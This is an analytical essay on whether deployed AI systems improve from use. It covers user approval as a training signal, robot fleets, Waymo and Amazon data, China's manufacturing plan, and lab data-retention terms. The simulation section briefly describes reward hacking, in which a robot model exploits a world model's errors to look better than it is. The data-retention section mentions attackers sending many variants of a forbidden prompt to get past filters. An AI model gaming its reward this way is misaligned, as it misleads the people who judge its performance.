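Before any training, Kongsilp's reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures in the retail tasks. At those rates, 89% of the approved attempts would be real successes if the model succeeded half the time, but only 48% would be real successes if it succeeded 10% of the time. In the airline tasks, the reader found approval after 6% of successes and 30% of failures, perhaps partly because the right response to some customers was to refuse. If the model succeeded 25% of the time, only 6% of the approved attempts would be real successes, so a developer would do better to pick attempts at random.

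Longer and more specialised tasks make this worse. The model succeeds less often, and users find it harder to tell success from failure, so *h* and *f* move closer together. If they are equal, approval doesn't indicate whether the work was right. For example, a shopkeeper might ask an agent to prepare her tax return because she doesn't know tax law. She can see that the return is finished and easy to read, but she can't tell whether the law allows a deduction it claims.

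Users remain the best judges of what they wanted. Even if the shopkeeper can't check the deduction, she knows that the agent left out her second shop. Some users are also experts, and an accountant using the same agent might catch the error, if she checks. So user feedback remains useful for learning what people want long after it stops reliably showing whether the work is correct.

### Outcomes, delayed verdicts and experts

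One remedy is to check the result instead of asking the user. In Kongsilp's shop, the model that learned from true outcomes kept its gains for a year. In customer service, true outcomes were not enough. About three quarters of the successful conversations concerned airlines, where the model was already best. After training on the successful conversations, the larger model rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, on which it had not trained. The tests were small and didn't include a comparison model without this training, but a developer that trains only on successes may need to balance them across types of task.

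Many outcomes appear late, as when a customer returns a pair of shoes or the tax office rejects a deduction two years later. Kongsilp suggests learning from such events because they don't depend on politeness, but hasn't tested this. The delay is a drawback, since in Meta's experiment, fresh conversations were more useful than old ones. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, so feedback that took six months to arrive would usually be about a version at least two updates old. It could still help to train a reward model or correct a test, even if it came too late for direct RL.

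Expert graders are quicker than chat users. Meta relied on trained annotators for its main reward, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that hadn't shown up in users' ratings. But experts are expensive, and they disagree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs of replies. Training raised a reward model's accuracy from about 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but its accuracy at matching a randomly picked annotator's choice stayed at about 59%.

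As at NVIDIA, experts can still use users' conversations to find problems. Meta found in its logs that its characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. Engineers collected examples of the failure and had annotators compare more replies in Hindi, and the failure rate on a set of hard cases fell from 75% to 1.5%.

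## Can factories, vehicles and robots supply the same kind of loop?

Physical work often gives a clear result, such as whether a cardboard box holds together, whereas a chat user may thank a model for a wrong answer. Physical work also produces data that developers can't copy from the web, which has many instructions for making coffee but little on how a hand should move while making it. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general models for controlling robots, trained a standard vision-language model, which works with images and text, on a set of manual tasks, but the model never completed one. The company's own model, which had already learned from a large amount of robot data, succeeded in 52% of attempts.

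The case for a loop could therefore be stronger here than in coding, where developers can train models on public code. But physical data are slow to collect. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots working from mid-morning to early evening made 9,834 attempts, and people had to reset the scene between attempts. Cursor's editor handles about 40,000 times as many requests in a day. Data from one machine may also be of little use on another.

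### From a sensor reading to a better setting

A made-up factory shows what such a loop needs. It moulds plastic lids, 3% of which come out warped. A sensor records the temperature of the molten plastic, and a camera at the end of the line checks each lid. After three months, engineers train a model on these records to predict warping. The model predicts more warping when the plastic is hotter, which suggests turning the heat down.

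That could be a mistake, because the operators had been raising the temperature whenever a batch of damp pellets arrived, and damp pellets warp more at any temperature. The log therefore doesn't separate the effect of the higher temperature from the effect of the damp pellets. The same problem arose with the support assistant, which sent links mostly to people with easy questions.

To find out what the temperature does, the engineers have to vary it themselves. A program picks 200°C or 206°C at random each hour. Suppose 3.0% of lids warp at the lower setting and 2.4% at the higher. By the usual standards for an A/B test, detecting this difference takes about 11,000 lids per setting. A machine that makes a lid every ten seconds would produce that many in under three days. In practice the test would take longer, because lids from the same batch of pellets tend to share faults, so the engineers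 need to cover many batches. They then run the machine at 206°C for a month while a similar machine keeps the old setting. If the gap persists, the plant can credit the higher temperature with reducing warped lids by a fifth.

The engineers need records that a factory may have had no reason to keep. These cover the setting the operator chose, the temperature the sensor read, the batch of pellets, and the lids thrown away before they reached the camera. The sensor and camera clocks also have to agree, or the engineers will match lids to the wrong temperatures. A machine that has run well at one setting for ten years may have produced terabytes of readings with no information about any other setting.

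The lid experiment warps about 70 extra lids. Engineers can't experiment as freely in a plant where one bad setting can ruin a week's output or injure someone, and the most valuable data may be too risky to collect.

### Miles and rare events

Cars collect data much faster than a moulding machine, though most of it is repetitive. The most detailed public study comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 5.6 million miles of driving, about 447,000 hours, to train 84 models. Each model used five seconds of traffic data to predict the movements of up to eight road users over the next eleven seconds.

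Prediction errors fell steadily as the models received more computing power, roughly following the power laws found for language models. The best use of ten times the computing power was a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The decline in errors also began to level off, perhaps because the data set was limited or because some of what people do in traffic is unpredictable.

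Baniodeh and colleagues then adapted the models to drive a simulated car. Models with more training failed fewer of the 30-second scenarios. The car failed a scenario if it collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. This measure favours driving like that person, so a model would fail if it stopped for a good reason the person had missed.

These results support the claim that more driving data and computing power make a better model of traffic. They don't establish that a deployed fleet improves itself. Every mile in the data set came from a car with a human safety driver at the wheel, and the study deliberately left out miles that the cars had driven themselves. Waymo could have obtained this data without carrying passengers.

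A fleet looks more useful when you count the other vehicles its sensors record. In one result, models trained only on those vehicles could still predict the Waymo car's path fairly well, and ten miles of observing them were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. But Waymo's own sensors recorded all of these vehicles, so the result may not hold for footage from other cars.

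Mileage exaggerates how much a fleet learns because, as Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge, so many of the miles are ordinary driving in a straight line. Their data set covers 5.6 million miles, so if a dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles, the data set contains about six examples of it. Doubling the data would add about six more.

Tesla is in a different position because its customers do the driving. A billion miles would contain about 1,000 examples of the same situation, but the company would have to find them. Suppose the cars save only the miles with hard braking or other warning signs, and these make up one mile in 1,000 but include 80% of the dangerous situations. Tesla would then have a million miles to examine, with an example every 1,250 miles instead of every million. A good filter therefore matters as much as a large fleet. To show that customers' driving improves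 its software, Tesla would need to train one model with the data from these miles and another without it, then test both on rare situations that neither had seen.

Large fleets are also useful for testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in a million miles takes about three million miles without a failure. If there is one failure, it takes nearly five million.

### Robots that practise

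The loop is harder to start for robot arms than for cars, because nobody has been recording millions of hours of people operating them. Developers usually begin with demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot by remote control and a model learns to copy the movements. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) explains why copying isn't enough. When the robot makes a small mistake, such as gripping a cup too low, it ends up in a situation the demonstrations didn't include. This makes a larger mistake more likely, and the errors build up until the task fails.

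The company's method, called Recap, adds coaching and practice. A person takes over when the robot goes wrong and shows it how to recover. People also label each attempt as a success or a failure, and a second model learns from these labels to estimate how many steps remain until the task is done. If an espresso robot picks up the coffee holder at a bad angle, it may fail only later, when it tries to fit the holder into the machine. The estimated number of remaining steps can rise at the moment of the bad grip, so training can attribute the failure to the grip. The robot's model then trains on all of its actions, each labelled as better or worse than expected. When the robot is at work, its software prompts the model only for better-than-expected actions.

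Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, report what two rounds of this training achieved on three tasks:

| Task | Robot's attempts per round | With human corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 | None | Over 90% success after one round, 50% more items per hour after two |
| Assembling boxes | 960 | 360 | About 90% success at folding and labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |
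| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 600 | None | 97% success |

The two tasks without corrections are the best evidence that robots can improve from their own experience. Corrections still help with large mistakes, though they do little for speed. In box assembly, the success rate rose after both rounds, but boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and rose after the second. Someone who measured only hourly output after the first round would have concluded that the loop had made the robot worse.

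On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the robot completed more than twice as many jobs per hour as it had after demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. Its final success rate on espresso was above 90%. Physical Intelligence also reports that the espresso success rate more than doubled, but this can't describe the same comparison as the halved failures. Doubling implies a starting rate below 50%, while halving the failures implies one of about 80%.

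The robot also assembled and labelled 59 boxes for packaging chocolates in a working factory. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 5%.

A partner whose robots pack orders at customers' sites told Physical Intelligence that success rates and speed had improved with each new generation of Physical Intelligence's models. This is evidence from real businesses, but the newest generation also had a larger base model and more data from other robots, so the partner's report doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from work at customers' sites.

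### What happens when the fleet grows

A model can learn from the pooled experience of several robots, as a search engine learns from its many users. *Learning While Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on the shared experience of 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, a Chinese company. The robots restocked shelves, brewed tea, mixed cocktails, made juice and packed shoes. Their average score rose from 0.76 with demonstrations alone to 0.95 after about 60 robot-hours of live training, during which people sometimes intervened.

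Nearly two thirds of this gain came before the live training, when reinforcement learning on existing recordings raised the score to 0.88. Those recordings included old failures and mistakes that people had staged on purpose. On the four long tasks, the live stage contributed about half the gain, raising the score from 0.79 to 0.91.

The scores on these long tasks are averages over steps, so they overstate the robots' reliability. If a robot completes each of seven steps 91% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all seven, which is what a user needs, only 52% of the time.

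*Learning from Fleet Experience* measures success on whole tasks. Its robots, also from AgiBot, first learned from demonstrations and succeeded in an average of 36.3% of attempts across five tasks. Training on human corrections raised that average to 81.0%. After that, people gave the robots no more movements to copy and only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
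|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The robots improved by training on their own attempts, but the gains depended on which moments the training emphasised. When a robot failed, the system took roughly the last three seconds before the failure and searched the successful attempts for similar moments. The model then practised those moments more often. In a test with 16 robots packaging phones, the model reached 86.7% with this method. When it trained on all successful attempts equally, it fell from 79.2% to 64.2%.

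With a small fleet of eight robots, success on the stool and phone packaging tasks fell below the starting level. But with 96 robots instead of 16, failures on phone packaging fell from 16 in 120 trials to 2, an eightfold drop with six times the data. In the minimal model, this corresponds to a *b* of about 1.2, compared with the assumed value of 0.1.

Applying this figure to AI in general would be unwise. With only two failures in 120 trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5.9%, and at 5.9% *b* would be about 0.45. The larger fleet added variety as well as volume to the data, because robots of the same model differ slightly. The task was also narrow, and a few kinds of mistake may have caused most of the failures. Still, the early gains from adding robot data may be much steeper than those from adding records of conversations.

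The robots did better than people who steered them remotely, by 16.7 percentage points on average, but this doesn't mean they were better than a packer working by hand. The remaining human labour also affects the economics of the loop, because a factory won't want to pay someone to reset the table thousands of times a day. On a real packing line, the next phone would arrive without anyone resetting the table, but the line would also have to deal with the failures.

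### A warehouse with plenty of data

Unlike a robotics laboratory, Amazon has plenty of robot data. Hundreds of thousands of mobile robots carry shelves and packages around its warehouses, and *DeepFleet* (2025) describes models trained on their movements. The most accurate model had 97 million weights and learned from about 5 million robot-hours of data. If 250,000 robots each worked 20 hours a day, they would produce that much data in one day.

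The researchers had the models predict every robot's movements for the next minute. The best model's predicted paths were off by 8.7 metres on average, after allowing for differences in timing, and it predicted the share of time robots lost to congestion with an error of 3.4%. A model with 900 million weights that treated the warehouse floor as an image had a congestion error of 187%, despite training on about 3 million robot-hours of data. Model design evidently mattered a great deal, even with that much data.

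The paper tests how accurate the traffic predictions are, not whether they improve deliveries. It names forecasting congestion and choosing better routes as future uses, but the logs cover only traffic under Amazon's current rules. To complete the loop, Amazon would have to let a model change some routes, preferably in randomly chosen warehouses or at randomly chosen times, and measure whether packages left sooner.

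### Does experience move between plants?

If a record helps only the machine that produced it, a company with a thousand factories has a thousand small loops. Suppose the lid factory sends its finding to a second plant. The second plant's sensor sits closer to the heater, so plastic that reads 206°C there is cooler than plastic with the same reading at the first plant. One plant counts a slightly bent lid as waste, while the other sells it at a discount. The second plant also buys drier pellets. The setting that reduced waste at the first plant could therefore increase it at the second, even though their spreadsheets have the same columns.

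*Learning from Fleet Experience* found that when human corrections came from a single robot, success on the three harder tasks could fall below what demonstrations alone had achieved. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding robots fixed this, and the final models worked on two robots that had supplied no training data. So experience does transfer between robots of the same model doing the same task, but the study didn't test another make of robot or another company's factory.

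Amazon can go further because it owns the warehouses. *DeepFleet* converts every floor into the same format, a map of locations and permitted moves, with each robot's position, direction, destination and load. The format works for both warehouses that store goods and those that sort packages. The researchers tested the models on seven days of held-out data from seven floors. *DeepFleet* does not make clear whether the models had trained on other days from those floors. If they had, the test did not measure transfer between sites.

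Two competing manufacturers have no common owner to impose a shared data format, and either may refuse to share its data. (The next section covers who has the right to use machine data.) Siemens, the German engineering group, is developing a foundation model for industry, a general model that firms can adapt to many tasks. It sells equipment and software to many manufacturers, so it could reach a wider range of plants than Amazon, but it would need those customers to cooperate.

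A useful test of transfer would measure how much local data it saves. A developer could train a model on data from 20 plants, install it in another plant, and count the days until it performed as well as a model trained there from scratch. Even if the transferred model made many mistakes at first, it might still be valuable if it reached that level in two days instead of three months. None of these studies reports such a test between factories with different owners.

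### How far can simulation replace real operation?

Simulation could supply some of the missing experience, since a simulated robot can practise continuously without damaging real objects. How well this works depends on what the simulator has to predict. Amazon's robots move between fixed points, so simple rules are enough to predict where a robot will be after a given move. It is harder to predict which moves the other robots will make. A simulator for folding shirts has to predict how the cloth will crease, and one for arranging flowers has to predict how the stems will swing as the robot moves them.

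Developers can also train a "world model", which learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a robot's model trained on its predictions may learn to exploit errors in them and appear to do much better than it really does. This is a form of reward hacking in which the flaw is in the simulated environment rather than the reward.

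Even an honest search can go wrong this way. Suppose the lid factory simulates 1,000 combinations of temperature and pressure, each of which would actually warp 3% of the lids. If the simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the best-looking combination will appear to warp about 1.4%. The factory would expect to halve its waste, but 3% of the lids would still warp.

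The simulation could still save a lot of work if its errors are small compared with the real differences between settings, because the engineers could try the ten most promising combinations on a real machine instead of all 1,000. *Physical AI* similarly concludes that world models are useful for comparing candidates, predicting risks and adding training data, but can't replace measurements of physical results. A plant also needs those measurements to keep its simulator accurate as machines wear and suppliers change.

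### China's plan and the advantage of having many factories

China's government has made a loop between factories and AI part of its industrial policy. In January 2026, the industry ministry posted a plan that it had drawn up with seven other government bodies. A translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), gives these targets for 2027:

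- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical application scenarios in wide use

An initiative called "Model-Data Resonance" describes a loop in which demand for models is supposed to draw data out of companies and the data to improve the models. The plan encourages large state-owned companies to provide places to try the technology, and local governments to help firms pay for computing power and models. It also calls for training grounds for humanoid robots.

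These are aims rather than results, and the headline targets measure quantity but not impact. An agent that one workshop tried for a week could count as much towards the 1,000 as one that cut waste in a hundred plants, and a dataset counts even if it helps no one outside the company that supplied it.

The argument that China has an advantage rests on its manufacturing sector, which is the world's largest and so contains more machines, products and faults to learn from. If companies record this experience and developers can pool it, the developers' models should work better in factories. More factories will then use the models, which will produce more data to improve them. Rivals couldn't catch up by collecting data from the web, because the necessary data aren't there.

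The robot experiments lend this some support. Larger fleets generally produced better models, and data from a single robot could make a model worse. Both fleet studies used a Chinese company's robots, so at least one Chinese manufacturer already has the technology to run such a loop. A government that can direct state-owned companies may also find it easier to create common formats and persuade plants to share data.

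But the same experiments suggest that a country may not need many factories to learn any one task. A fleet of 96 robots reached 98.3% on phone packaging, and a medium-sized company in another country could afford a fleet that size. A huge manufacturing sector would then help mainly by offering thousands of different tasks, and only if someone recorded each one. The plan calls for turning companies' raw data into high-quality datasets, which suggests that much of China's industrial experience isn't yet in a form that models can use.

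National borders also don't determine who holds the data. Amazon can combine records from its warehouse robots around the world, but that doesn't give it the data of any country's whole industry. A Chinese factory that doesn't share its records with competitors adds little to a national advantage, however advanced its machines are.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how well what a model learns in some factories transfers to others. Researchers could test this by training one model on data from many factories and another on the same amount of data from a few, then installing both in a plant abroad. If the first model needed far less local data to work well, a broad manufacturing base would be hard to replace. If a few weeks of the plant's own records were enough for the second model to catch up, China's main advantage would be its large number of customers for industrial AI, whose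 payments could fund better models even if their data never left the factory.

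## Who may train on a company's data, and who keeps the gain?

A factory's machine logs can't improve a general AI model if the model's developer has promised not to train on them. The leading developers promise this to business customers by default, but not to people who use a chatbot at home.

### What the terms allow

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, but doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic follows much the same rule. Both also sell API access, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

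| Service | Training by default | How to change it | Usual storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes | Switch it off for new chats | Until the user deletes the chat |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | No | Opt in, where OpenAI offers this | Varies with plan and settings |
| OpenAI API | No, since March 2023 | Opt in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, longer for some features |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes | Switch it off | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
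| Claude for Work, Claude Enterprise | No | Send feedback or otherwise agree | Until the customer deletes the chat |
| Anthropic API | No | Send feedback or join a sharing programme | Up to 30 days |

These periods have exceptions. If Anthropic's filters flag a business chat as a breach of its rules, it may keep the chat for up to two years, as it explains in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

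Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in. In August 2025 it switched to training on them unless users opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Many people never change default settings. If one user in ten does, a developer gets data from 10% of users when training is off by default and from 90% when it is on. In the minimal model, nine times as much useful data raises quality by about 25%. Anthropic's change probably had a smaller effect, because existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*).

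The new terms also cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when people use it through a personal account. A programmer who does her company's work on her own subscription may therefore contribute her employer's code to training, even if the employer's contract with Anthropic rules that out.

Business accounts can also release records through feedback. If an employee presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* A claims handler who gives a draft letter a thumbs-down could therefore hand over everything she pasted into the chat about the claimant. Anthropic first separates the feedback from the user's identity, and an administrator can disable the buttons.

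Google and Microsoft also promise business customers not to train on their content by default. In most countries, Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API let it use prompts from developers on the free tier to improve its products, but not prompts from paying customers. Cursor's 2025 terms let it train on prompts, code snippets and actions in the editor when a setting called Privacy Mode was off. When the setting was on, nobody could train on the customer's code. The trillions of tokens that went into Grok 4.5 should therefore have come from customers who had Privacy Mode off, a group that probably includes few large companies.

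### The records that developers can't use

Under these rules, a developer may train on a tenant's chat about a burst pipe but not on her insurer's file on the claim. The chat gives only her account and ends when she closes the window. The file contains the photographs, the plumber's invoice, the adjuster's corrections and, a year later, a record of any challenge to the payout. It shows how an expert handled the whole claim and how it turned out, which chat records rarely do.

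Businesses supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. Anthropic does not train on these customers' content by default, but their payments can help fund the next model.

This problem affects coding less because many programmers pay for personal subscriptions and work on their own projects, whereas nurses and claims handlers can't take their files home. This may be one more reason coding assistants have learned more from use than other professional tools.

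### Do labs train on business data anyway?

Some large customers suspect that AI developers train on their data. A developer has to store a conversation to train on it, so companies with sensitive data often ask for zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes this kind of agreement, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or replies after it has answered.

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew this option for its most capable models, including Fable 5. It explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. It would keep records for 30 days, and by default none of its staff could read them. Customers using Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, got conflicting accounts of where the records would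 go. Anthropic wrote that they would stay with Amazon, while InfoQ (2026) quoted Amazon as warning that they would leave its security boundary.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In September, after talks with more than 100 business customers, Anthropic relented. It is building a system that keeps the monitoring records in cloud storage the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

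Companies remained suspicious after the rule ended. Later that month, some cut back their use of the labs' models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, wanted a guarantee of zero retention that Anthropic could not revoke, and Nvidia kept Anthropic's models away from its more sensitive work, according to NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*. Palantir's demand is understandable, because OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model. Other companies stopped using the labs' servers altogether. Northrop Grumman, an aerospace company, runs open models on computers with no outside connection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy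 concerns*.

These reactions show that companies are worried, but not that their worry is justified. Some of the loudest critics also have a commercial interest in that worry. Palantir competes with the labs to install AI in large companies, and Microsoft markets private cloud systems to customers who distrust the labs.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has trained on business data in breach of its terms. In the best-known precedent, which predates the current rules, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that people had submitted through its API. It stopped training on API data by default only in March 2023. NDTV also mentions claims that OpenAI may have trained on user data to help solve a maths problem. Even if it did, it might not have broken any promise, because it is allowed to train on consumers' chats.

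An outsider would find a breach hard to detect. A company could put an invented product name into thousands of prompts and ask the developer's next model about it. A correct answer would suggest that the developer had trained on the prompts, but the company would learn little from a wrong one, because models can't repeat most of what they train on and the developer may have removed the name before training.

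The labs have a strong reason to keep their promise not to train on business data, since they could lose their best customers over one proven breach. A secret policy of breaking it is therefore unlikely, but they could still train on the data by accident. Cursor's engineers, for example, unintentionally included their own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data.

A lab can also learn from business customers without breaking a promise not to train on their data. C Spire, a telecoms company, has contracts that forbid OpenAI and Anthropic from training on its data but let them collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this usage data shows which applications it has connected to the models. Tom's Hardware reports that the labs do not train on the usage data, but they could still count the connections to see which tasks matter.

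### Sharing by choice

A developer can also ask companies for their data. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme in which an organisation lets Anthropic train on its programmers' Claude Code sessions. The organisation can leave at any time, but Anthropic keeps the sessions already shared for up to two years. The resulting improvements go to all of Anthropic's customers, so a company that takes part also helps any competitors among them.

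Some users would gladly make this trade. *A proposal to fix the broken feedback loop*, which Hazaiah posted on a Google forum for developers, asks AI companies for a switch that would let them train on a customer's API requests. It describes a programmer who works in Koka, a little-used language. Documentation to teach the model Koka took up 125,000 of the 135,000 tokens in its context, and the programmer would have to supply it again in the next session. The example shows how users must repeat work when a model doesn't learn from use. But the documentation had been public for years, so an AI company could have trained on it without seeing the programmer's sessions, if it had known that anyone was interested in Koka.

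AI developers can also pay companies for their data. *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists data from partnerships among OpenAI's training sources. A company that is paid for its data gets a definite return, while one that opts in to sharing it only gets a model that everyone else can also use.

HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, learned how much this matters to customers when it announced a plan to pool business contact details, employers' names and signals about which email addresses worked. The plan was meant to give every customer better records of potential buyers, and it included every account by default. Within days HubSpot dropped it and promised that any such feature in future would be opt-in, according to TechRadar's *AI vendors are relearning the oldest rule in the data business*. Andy Frawley, who wrote the article, runs the marketing data company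 Data Axle, so he has a stake in how people see data pooling.

Sales teams had spent years cleaning their contact lists, and HubSpot's plan would have improved their competitors' tools while giving them nothing in return. Frawley argues that this, rather than privacy, was the main objection, because HubSpot had said it would never share customers' core records without permission. Suppose one company's contacts are 95% accurate and its competitor's are 70%. If pooling brings both to 96%, the careful company gains 1 percentage point and the careless one gains 26. Under an opt-in rule, the careful company will probably stay out, leaving the pool without the accurate records it most needs.

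In the 1990s, catalogue retailers formed cooperatives to share sales data. Each member contributed its sales records and received lists of likely buyers, but never a competitor's customer file. Members that stopped contributing no longer received the lists. That rule is harder to apply to AI because a company that leaves can have its records deleted, but the developer can't easily remove what the model has already learned from them.

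In *Up the Stack*, an essay on how AI companies could become profitable, Narayanan and Kapur call the flywheel of training on business customers' data "as-yet-unrealized". They warn that one willing customer in each industry may be enough to start it. One insurer could supply enough examples to teach a model what a claims file looks like, but the model would also learn that insurer's habits, much as human corrections from a single robot sometimes made a shared robot model worse. Data from a second and third customer might be far more useful than data from the first, and the developer would have to persuade those customers too.

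### A model for one customer

A company that doesn't want its data to help competitors can still use it to fine-tune a model for itself. According to ConductAtlas's summary of OpenAI's terms, OpenAI reserves a fine-tuned model for the customer that created it. The feedback loop then stays within that company and doesn't improve the general model.

The customer also depends on OpenAI, because the tuned model runs on OpenAI's servers. It can avoid this by tuning an open model that it runs itself. The hedge fund Bridgewater reported such a case in June 2026. On six document-analysis tasks, the best general models scored about 50%, and less than 80% even with prompts written by the fund's experts. An open Chinese model that Bridgewater had fine-tuned on its experts' judgements scored 84.7%. It made at least 23% fewer mistakes than the general models with expert prompts, and it cost about a fourteenth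 as much to run. Bridgewater chose the tasks and supplied the right answers, so the result is weak evidence about other work. It suggests, though, that some expert judgement is easier to show in examples than to write down as instructions.

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that companies are increasingly interested in this kind of control. As more of them tune their own models, less expert work passes through the labs' systems.

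### Engineers inside the client's office

The labs have also started sending forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a client company, learn how it operates and build AI systems around its needs. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a company for this work, known as DeployCo, with more than $4 billion from 19 investors, and kept majority control. Anthropic announced a similar firm, Ode, with $1.5 billion from backers including Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. Ode has about 160 engineers, according to *Frontier Labs’ FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026).

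Neither lab publishes a count of such engineers, so Barron's used LinkedIn profiles and recent acquisitions to estimate that the two together had about 800 by mid-November. Microsoft, Amazon and Google are making similar investments, and Tunguz, an investor, puts the five companies' commitments over 12 months at $9.75 billion.

Clients worry about what the engineers take back to the AI labs. Semafor's *The mistrust of AI labs bubbles over* compares the engineers' work to reconnaissance and notes that Anthropic already sells products for law and design firms. When asked why clients should trust Anthropic not to steal their business, its head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, called the question fair and replied that Claude Code hadn't killed Cursor or Replit, two other coding products.

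Suppose an engineer from an AI lab spends three months at an insurer, building an agent that handles water damage claims. She works with the claims files, which the insurer's contract bars the lab from training on. She also learns that adjusters spend half their time reconciling plumbers' invoices, and that the model fails when two invoices cover the same repair. She will still know this when she returns to the lab, where her colleagues could build a training environment with invented invoices that overlap.

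The tests used to check the agent fall between the files and that general knowledge, and they are more valuable to the lab than either. To create them, the engineer and the insurer's experts assemble 400 old claims, agree on the correct payout for each, and write rules for scoring the agent's decisions. This gives the lab the realistic tasks and reliable scores that reinforcement learning needs. Even without the 400 claims, the scoring rules would help a lab write new test claims. A contract that forbids training on "customer data" may not make clear who owns those rules, so a careful client would name them in the contract.

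DeployCo and Ode do not publish their contracts with clients, so outsiders can't tell how often such material reaches the labs. The labs' general terms suggest that clients' files stay with the clients, but that the labs learn which tasks matter. That knowledge may also help a lab sell more. Nuthalapati (2026), in *The AI Race Is No Longer About Better Models*, argues that the team inside a business learns where the business wastes time and makes mistakes, and that this knowledge determines what the client buys next.

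### What EU law adds

A company needs access to machine data before it can share them. The moulding machine in the lid factory may send its temperature readings straight to the machine's manufacturer. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives the user of a connected machine a right to such data. The factory can request the readings free of charge or tell the manufacturer to send them to another company, such as an AI developer. That company may have to pay a reasonable fee.

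The manufacturer also needs a contract with the factory before it can use non-personal readings itself. Other rules apply to personal data. To train a model on readings from a thousand customers' machines, the manufacturer therefore needs each customer's agreement. In practice, it may get this through a clause in the sales contract that few customers read.

The right covers readings and the information needed to interpret them, but not conclusions the manufacturer has drawn with its own algorithms. Nobody may use the data to build a competing machine. The factory also can't use this right to pass its readings to Google, Amazon, Microsoft or other companies that the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", though it could pass them to a smaller AI developer. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would let manufacturers withhold trade secrets that might leak to countries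 with weaker protection.

The Data Act lets factories share data that an equipment manufacturer controls, but doesn't make them share with one another. This helps a developer whose customers are willing to share that data, but gives no incentive to factories that want to keep their methods from competitors.

Personal data come under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When an insurer uses an AI service to process claims, the insurer normally decides the purpose and the AI company acts on its instructions. If the AI company trained its own general model on the claims, it would be using them for its own purpose and would need its own legal basis. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that a developer's "legitimate interest" can provide one. The developer must show that the data are necessary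 for training and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Medical details, which appear in many claims files, have stricter protection. An insurer therefore can't make its files available for training just by agreeing on its customers' behalf.

### Who keeps the gain?

The party that supplies the data often isn't the one that profits from the improvement.

| Arrangement | Who gets the better model | Who is likely to keep most of the gain |
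|---|---|---|
| Lab trains on consumers' chats | All of the lab's users | The lab, or users if competition keeps prices low |
| Company opts in to training | All of the lab's customers | The same, while the company shares the benefit with competitors |
| Software vendor pools its customers' data | All of the vendor's customers | The vendor, and customers whose own data are poor |
| Lab hosts a model tuned for one customer | That customer | Shared, depending on how easily the customer can leave |
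| Customer tunes and runs an open model | That customer | The customer |
| Lab's engineers work at the client | The client, and perhaps later clients | Depends on the contract and on how easily the client can leave |

In several rows, the result depends on whether customers can switch. Narayanan and Kapur argue that a lab selling only access to a model will struggle to keep any gain, because at least three labs offer models of similar quality at similar cost, and software can easily send each request to the cheapest. Competition should then push the price down towards the cost of running the model, so customers would get most of the benefit of any improvement, including improvements that came from their own data.

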